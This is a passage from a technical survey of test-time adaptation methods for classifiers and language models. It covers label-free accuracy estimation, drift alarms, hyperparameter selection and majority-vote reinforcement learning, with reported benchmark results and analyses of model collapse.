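| AETTA | 6.00 | 5.74 | 9.24 |
| Average confidence | 15.27 | 40.71 | 19.71 |
| Agreement with the model before its latest update | 23.87 | 54.41 | 66.93 |
| Agreement with the source model | 20.45 | 17.16 | 15.18 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 14.04 | 22.32 | 26.15 |

Some of AETTA's remaining gap is due to chance. If a model's underlying accuracy is 50%, its accuracy on a batch of 64 differs from that by about 5 points on average. A gap of 6 points is therefore good, but the averages include weaker cases, such as a gap of 19.22 points with SoTTA on ImageNet-C.

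The simpler estimates of accuracy were far off when the model collapsed. EATA collapsed on CIFAR100-C but remained confident, so its average confidence was 77 points off its actual accuracy. Comparing the model with its previous version gave an estimate that was off by 94 points, because the two versions shared nearly all their wrong answers. Comparing a teacher with its student would be similarly unreliable, since the loss trains them to agree.

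Agreement with the source model showed the reverse pattern. Lee and colleagues first made small adversarial changes to the images so that uncertain predictions were more likely to count as disagreements. The estimate was off by 2 points on the collapsed EATA run. It was off by 20 with CoTTA, which had improved on the source model and so had to disagree with it wherever it corrected a mistake.

How often the two models disagree on the unchanged inputs limits how much their accuracy can differ, because an input can be a negative or positive flip only if they answer it differently. If they differ on 5% of questions, the student's accuracy is within 5 points of the source model's, but if they differ on 40%, the student could be far better or far worse.

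AETTA would be easy to run on most BERT-type language models because they already contain dropout layers. But if all ten runs misclassify a sarcastic review as positive, that review adds nothing to the estimated error. An adaptation step already takes about as long as four forward passes, so adding the ten runs to check every batch would make the procedure take about 3.5 times as long. Checking one batch in ten would add 25% to the running time.

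Lee and colleagues also used the estimate to decide when to reset the model. They reset it if the five latest estimates were lower than the five before them, or if an estimate fell below a threshold such as 20%. This raised accuracy by 48.6 points with EATA and 36.8 with Tent. SAR's rule, which resets the model when the loss gets too low, raised accuracy by 24.1 points with Tent and gave no gain with EATA.

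The resets mostly harmed methods that were already working. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points with SAR, 6.0 with RoTTA and 5.0 with SoTTA, while CoTTA gained 1.6. False alarms are a likely cause. Even on the strictest reading of the rule, five independent estimates would all fall below the previous five by chance once in 252 checks. AETTA also smooths its estimates, which makes runs of low values more common. The estimate can also fall because the inputs get harder, even when adaptation has done no damage.

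### An alarm with a limited false-alarm rate

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal method. It raises an alarm when, with high probability, the average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. The developer sets the acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, however long it runs. Unlike AETTA, the method needs labelled source data.

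Since the stream has no labels, the program counts uncertain predictions instead of errors. It flags an input if one minus the highest probability is above a threshold. For right-or-wrong errors, the bound is essentially

stream error ≥ share of stream inputs flagged − share of source inputs flagged although correct

Suppose the source model gets 10% of source inputs wrong and the tolerance is 5 points, so the limit is 15%. If the program flags 30% of the stream, and it flagged 4% of source inputs even though the model got them right, the stream error is at least 30 − 4 = 26%. This is above the limit, so the alarm sounds once there are enough inputs to rule out chance.

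The bound assumes that correct but uncertain answers are no more common in the stream than in the source data, unless enough confident errors offset the increase. Shifts that lower a model's confidence without changing its answers, as typing errors could easily do, would break this assumption and cause false alarms. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a paper about labelling on a budget, notes that many shifts lower confidence in this way, and uses this to explain why entropy minimisation can work.

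Confident errors cause the opposite problem, because the program doesn't flag them. Schirmer and colleagues partly address this by resetting the threshold for each adapted model on the labelled source data. If the student has become confidently wrong on that data too, the best threshold drops until the program flags nearly everything and raises the alarm. But if the student is confidently wrong only about Chinese questions, the English source data won't show it.

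Averaging from the start of the stream also delays the alarm. If the error is 10% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 90%, the average takes another 667 batches to pass 15%, even if every error is known. Schirmer and colleagues report that their alarm reliably detected excessive error and avoided false alarms across a range of datasets, shifts and adaptation methods.

### Choosing settings without labels

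Developers also need some estimate of accuracy to choose α, the learning rate and the restoration rate. With labels, they would try several values and keep the best. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested ten methods and found this choice extremely difficult in deployment, because an update that helps with the current batch also changes the weights used for every later one. Even using true labels to pick the best model for each batch helped at first but later made performance worse.

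In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without test labels. They ran each method with at least eight combinations of settings and used each criterion to pick one. The consistency criterion selects the model whose predictions change least when the images are altered. The table shows the accuracy with the chosen settings for Tent, AdaContrast and a version of Robust Mean Teacher (RMT) that uses no source data.

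| Method and test | Unadapted | Lowest entropy | Consistency | Source accuracy | 100 test labels | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR100-C | 53.55 | 5.32 | 59.56 | 59.93 | 59.17 | 60.16 |
| Tent, ImageNet-C | 17.97 | 1.52 | 29.79 | 27.98 | 30.29 | 31.37 |
| AdaContrast, CIFAR100-C | 53.55 | 63.69 | 37.97 | 64.43 | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 17.97 | 33.29 | 3.90 | 33.29 | 31.81 | 33.29 |
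| RMT, ImageNet-C | 17.97 | 23.76 | 23.76 | 28.81 | 30.51 | 31.54 |

Entropy is a very poor guide to errors in Tent, as is consistency in AdaContrast. Each criterion measures nearly the same thing that the method trains the model to improve, so a collapsed model can score very well. In a plain teacher-student loop, the corresponding criterion would be how well the student matches the teacher.

Sometimes it is better not to adapt the model. On DomainNet-126, Tent's best setting scored 52.24%, below the unadapted model's 54.71%. Any comparison of settings should therefore include the unadapted model.

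Settings that work on a short stream may also fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.68% accuracy with settings chosen on a different benchmark, but could have reached 60.36% with better ones. The best α depends on the stream's length too, as CoTTA's very slow teacher showed. Developers rarely know that length in advance, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that choosing α may require assumptions about it.

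Running several settings side by side and switching between them takes a lot of compute, and the switch may come late. On ImageNet-R, selecting by consistency first gave the best settings for SAR, but the chosen model's accuracy then declined steadily. The best model was not selected again until around batch 1,100.

Later work has not removed the problem. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image* (2025) found that entropy and consistency fluctuate too much under distribution shift to give stable results across hospitals. On text, Liu and colleagues' best threshold τ differed even between two versions of the same network, at 1.2 for the base model and 0.6 for the xTune model.

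A developer can't safely tune the settings one at a time. The share of source weights in a restored teacher depends on the restoration rate relative to 1 − α, so changing α changes the best restoration rate, and vice versa. Testing four values each of α, the learning rate and the restoration rate together means 64 combinations.

### Adding a second model or a few labels

A developer can run the unadapted model alongside the student and count how often their answers differ. This count limits how much adaptation can have changed accuracy, and the unadapted model's answers can serve as a fallback. The extra forward pass adds about 25% to the computation of an adaptation step. Based on Liu and colleagues' timings, running the unadapted model after CTTA-T would raise the time per question from 0.043 to 0.075 seconds, although a second processor could run it at the same time. A frozen teacher makes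 almost all of this extra computation unnecessary, because its ordinary predictions on unaltered text are already the unadapted model's answers.

Disagreements do not show which model is right, but a small labelled sample can. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, choosing settings with 100 randomly chosen labelled examples usually gave a score within one point of the best. For AdaContrast on DomainNet-126, however, the settings chosen this way scored 54.32%, just below the unadapted model, while the best settings scored 56.51%.

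The number of labels needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the developer labels n random questions and scores both models on them. If negative flips make up 8% of questions and positive flips 10%, the true gain is 2 points. The measured gain has a standard error of

√((0.08 + 0.10 − 0.02²) / n)

which is 4.2 points for 100 labels. At a similar rate of flips, the developer would need about 2,700 labels for CTTA-T's gain of 1.63 points to equal two standard errors. A loss as large as the plain loop's 13.55 points would need only about 55, assuming 20% negative flips and 6.45% positive ones. A small audit can therefore catch a collapse but cannot confirm a typical gain.

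Using both checks together reduces the number of labels needed. Questions that the two models answer identically cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so the developer can skip them. If the models disagree on a quarter of the questions, an audit of 2,700 questions needs about 675 labels.

The developer should choose the audit questions at random and keep them out of training. Labels for inputs chosen because they were difficult for the model would give a misleading estimate of its overall accuracy. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *WISE-ATTA* address a different use of labels, improving adaptation with a small number of them.

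An audit also has to include each new kind of input, since labelled English questions cannot show whether the model is failing on Chinese ones. At a minute per question, labelling 55 questions of a new kind would take just under an hour.

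## Does the method carry over to models that write their answers?

When the model is a classifier, the teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, so the student has a complete target in one step. A model that writes its answers picks one token at a time from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. Even a short paragraph can take too many forms for any program to list, so the teacher can't give the student a probability for each one.

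A written answer can take many correct forms. If the question is when a museum opened, "It opened in March 1911" and "March 1911" are equally correct, but training on a target built from one wording would penalize the other.

Comparing the teacher and student token by token avoids listing whole answers, but each token depends on the ones before it. If the student writes "18 ÷ 3 = 7" halfway through a calculation, that line becomes part of the teacher's input. The teacher's most probable next tokens may then continue from the 7, and its labels would train the student to continue the mistake. Even rare slips can spoil many answers. If each of 500 tokens has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer, 39% of answers contain at least one such token. The self-distillation experiments eased this problem by giving the teacher extra information, which an unlabelled stream does not supply.

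### Voting on the final answer

The usual substitute compares solutions only by their final answers. The model writes several solutions to the same question, choosing tokens partly at random. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of solutions with high rewards and lowers the probability of the others. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) named this method test-time reinforcement learning.

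Zuo and colleagues mostly used GRPO, in which the strength and direction of the push on solution i depend on its advantage:

advantage_i = (reward_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation cover all the solutions to one question.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the question "Three pens cost £2. How much do 18 pens cost?" The table shows two possible outcomes, one where the majority answer is right and one where it is wrong.

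| Final answer | Right majority: solutions | Advantage of each | Wrong majority: solutions | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | 2 | −0.77 |
| £27 | 2 | −1.29 | 3 | +1.29 |
| £36 | 1 | −1.29 | 1 | −0.77 |
| £6 | 0 | – | 1 | −0.77 |
| £54 | 0 | – | 1 | −0.77 |

If the majority answer is correct, every solution gets the same reward as it would from a true label. When the majority answer is £27, which is wrong, training makes that answer more likely and the two correct solutions less likely. Only the solutions ending in £36, £6 and £54 still get the reward that a true label would give them.

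Those three illustrate Zuo and colleagues' explanation of why voting can work even when many labels are wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started training on AIME problems, the majority answer was right for only 37% of them, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, when the majority answer used as the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received no reward.

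That 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. The advantages for one question always add up to zero, so the rewarded solutions together receive as strong a push as all the others combined. When the label is wrong, every rewarded solution is wrong too, so half of the total push reinforces wrong solutions, however many others correctly received zero reward.

Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this case from bad luck in a small sample, which more votes reduce. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time with 9 samples, 12% with 33 and 5% with 65. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when it passes strict consensus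 criteria, but a large wrong majority could pass those too.

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless got good results on mathematics. They sampled 64 solutions per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC is a second mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Model | AIME | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
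|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training on votes can also make a model more accurate than its original votes. On AMC, the average accuracy of a trained 1.5-billion-weight model's solutions was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of the untrained model's majority answers.

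Some of these gains probably come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, the same small model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level, although a model limited by its mathematics would normally do better on the easier ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cap of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. A few worked examples in the prompt might have produced part of that gain without changing any weights.

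### Rewarding agreement until every answer agrees

The reward measures agreement among a model's answers, so a model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with a nearly identical method, Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per step, and tested it on other competition problems.

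The model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting value on all three training sets. On two of them, this roughly matched the peak from training with true labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. Training on the MATH problems for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

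Once a model has collapsed this way, the reward cannot reverse the collapse. If all the solutions to a question agree, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Shafayat and colleagues included a small penalty for moving away from the unadapted model's predictions, but it did not prevent the collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by fixing the labels in advance. They had the unadapted model vote on every problem before training and used those labels throughout, which amounts to using a frozen teacher. Performance was comparable to that with changing labels. Frozen teachers also prevented most collapses in classifiers.

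Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also kept the reward from diverging from accuracy over three passes. Shafayat and colleagues could select these problems without labels, by the share of votes the majority answer received. But this selects for the model's confidence, so it would also let through problems on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

They also recommend using a small labelled set to find the peak and stopping there. On DAPO, 1% of the problems, about 174, was enough. The peak came at almost the same step on every test set, but all the test sets were mathematics competitions. On a stream with several domains, the best stopping point for English questions could be long before or after the best one for Chinese.

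### Letting a slow teacher vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, put a moving average in charge of the labels. In their version called Co-rewarding-II, each step works as follows:

1. The student writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
3. The teacher writes eight solutions of its own, and their majority answer becomes the label.
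4. The student's solutions earn rewards for matching that label, and GRPO updates the student.

The retention rate α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along half a cosine wave, so the teacher follows the student fairly quickly at first and hardly changes by the end. (The printed formula runs from 0.9901 to 1, which is nearly the same.) GRPO often already keeps a reference copy of the model in memory, and Zhang and colleagues use it as the teacher.

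Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen and Llama models on 7,500 MATH problems or 14,109 from DAPO. With 128 problems per step, training lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO, or about three passes through either set. The table averages their accuracy results over MATH500, AMC, AIME and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | Student votes | Frozen teacher votes | Slow teacher votes | True labels |
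|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 31.2 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The slow teacher added 1.7 to 4.0 points over voting by the student and 1.3 to 2.8 points over a frozen teacher. Its labels became more accurate during training, while the frozen teacher's stayed about the same. A gap of 1.3 to 2.8 points could well count as "comparable" in Shafayat and colleagues' plots, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree about frozen teachers.

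Most of the improvement over the untrained score has little to do with the teacher. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of MATH500 but only 27.8% of the much easier GSM8K, probably because it didn't present its answers in the form the grader required. Every voting method raised the GSM8K score to around 90%.

The table probably understates the benefit of stability, because the high scores for student votes seem to come from checkpoints saved before accuracy collapsed. For both problem sets, accuracy on a separate validation set collapsed during training with student votes but held steady with the slow teacher. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on its own votes works through a problem correctly, arrives at 142, and then gives the final answer as 0. Another version, Co-rewarding-I, has no teacher and takes the label for each question from votes on a paraphrase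 of it. It was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

These runs are too short to test the slow teacher's long-term stability. If the teacher updates once per step, θ0 still directly contributes about 22% of the teacher's weights after 300 steps. The cosine schedule also requires the length of training to be set in advance. On an open-ended stream, a developer would have to guess that length, and the teacher would stop following the student when the schedule ran out.

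*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the slow copy a smaller role. Of the 32 solutions to each problem, the student writes 24 and the slow copy, updated with an α such as 0.99, writes eight. The most common answer among all 32 becomes the label, but only the student's solutions earn rewards. If the student's solutions split 13 to 11 in favour of £27 over £12, and the slow copy's split 6 to 2 in favour of £12, the label is £12, by 17 votes to 15. Once 17 of the student's solutions agree, though, the slow copy can't change the label.

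M-GRPO also discards solutions whose entropy is unusually low for that question. The limit is the lower quartile of the entropies minus 0.75 times the interquartile range. With lower and upper quartiles of 0.30 and 0.50, the limit is 0.15. Unlike filters for classifiers, which usually discard uncertain predictions, this one discards the most confident solutions, because a sudden drop in entropy often accompanies collapse.

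Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH problems without their answers. The model scored 61.5% on MATH500 before training. The plain method, which uses only the student's votes, reached 79.2% at its best checkpoint but fell to 47.5% by the last one. M-GRPO, which adds the slow copy, finished at 79.7%, or 79.75% with the entropy filter. (The paper's table appears to mislabel the row without the filter.) So the slow copy mainly preserved a gain that the plain method had reached and then lost. Sampling more solutions per problem delayed the plain method's collapse but did not prevent it. The plain method needed 64 solutions per problem to reach 79.2%, and its best score with 32 was 74.05%.

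A slow teacher is less able to correct a student that writes its answers than one that classifies. With cross-entropy, the student gets a gradient whenever its probabilities differ from the teacher's. With rewards for matching an answer, it gets a gradient from the reward only if at least one of its solutions matches the label. If a collapsed student answers "0" eight times and the teacher's vote gives 142, all eight rewards are zero and so are all the advantages. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy still pulls the student back a little, but in Co-rewarding-II that copy is the teacher, which is drifting towards the student. The teacher therefore has to correct the student while the student still sometimes gives the right answer.

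### When the source model is too weak

Voting works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five models and six benchmarks and recorded accuracy at the end of training rather than peak accuracy. TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

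| Model | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 76.1 |

The three models that started lowest got worse, and they account for all seven failures across the benchmarks. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than size. The mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights improved on all six benchmarks, while the general model of the same size failed on three. The general model's final score of 10.9% is about what it would get by always choosing the same letter.

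A low starting score doesn't always mean failure, though. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH500. Answers there can be any number or expression, so wrong answers are likely to differ from each other, and the right answer can win with a small share of the votes. With ten multiple-choice options, wrong answers are more likely to land on the same letter. TTRL collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two weakest models, which both started below 1%.

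Zuo and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. This is awkward for adaptation, because a model's votes are least reliable on the inputs where it most needs help.

### From a fixed set of questions to a stream

None of these experiments adapts a model to a sequence of different domains. Zuo and colleagues adapted a fresh model to each benchmark, making 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through the 30 AIME problems. They list learning from continuously arriving data as future work. Repeated passes let a model return to a question after training on others, whereas in a stream it sees each question once.

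Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run comes closest to a stream of new inputs. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. At 16 problems per step, the model had by then seen 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 problems, so it was still on its first pass and had not repeated any. All the problems were in mathematics, so the collapse occurred without a change of domain.

When they trained on the 30 AIME problems instead, accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, after which the reward provides no gradient. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions disagree, and the model can earn the reward on all of them by giving one stock answer. Zhang and colleagues' results on a small set fit this explanation. When they trained and tested on the same 83 AMC problems, the slow teacher did slightly worse than plain voting, at 41.6% against 44.4%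 with Qwen2.5-7B and 49.3% against 51.4% with Qwen3-8B-Base. There was little collapse to prevent, and the teacher's lag may have slowed learning. A deployed model keeps receiving new questions, so its situation is more like training on the large set, where the slow teacher helped.

Some of the safeguards depend on repetition too. Wang, Wang and colleagues store a model's solutions to a question once they all agree. If a later vote on the same question contradicts them, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. Without this step, Llama's score on MATH500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. The model would never use the stored solutions on a stream where questions don't recur.

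Several studies also test whether training on one kind of problem harms other abilities. Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark improved its scores on the others. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU-Pro and instruction following with IFEval, and their results varied by model. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on both with the slow teacher. Llama's IFEval score fell from 57.3% to 49.9% after training on MATH, but it fell further with true labels, to 47.5%, so wrong labels were not the main cause. The largest loss on MMLU-Pro was for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 44.8% to 37.5% with the slow teacher. It fell less with student votes, to 43.4%, and with true labels, to 41.1%. A steady mathematics score therefore doesn't show that a model has kept its other knowledge.

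Voting also limits a stream to tasks where a program can check whether two answers are the same. If a model writes eight summaries of a restaurant review, all eight will probably differ and get one vote each. Checkable questions are also a problem when they have several right answers. Asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model might answer 11 four times, 13 three times and 17 once. Voting then penalises half the answers, although all eight are correct. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case and notes that most variants of TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears.

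The amount of computation is another obstacle. Co-rewarding-II writes 16 solutions to every question and TTRL writes 64, while a user needs only one. A developer could run the vote after replying, so that the user doesn't have to wait for it, but each question would still take at least 16 times the usual amount of generation, plus the training step.

### Learning from the text itself

A language model can adapt at test time without a teacher or votes by training on the incoming text, predicting each token from the ones before it as it did in its original training. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the actual next token as the target. Because the targets come from the text, they don't change when the model does, and wrong pseudo-labels cannot accumulate.

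But the targets are about the input, not the answer. Training on "Hardly a dull dish on the menu" teaches the model that "dull" can follow "hardly a", not that the review is favourable. This training may help when the vocabulary or style is unfamiliar. On questions full of typing errors, it would also train the model to make them. Even with correct targets, training can overwrite what the model has learned, so the model could still get worse at other languages or tasks.
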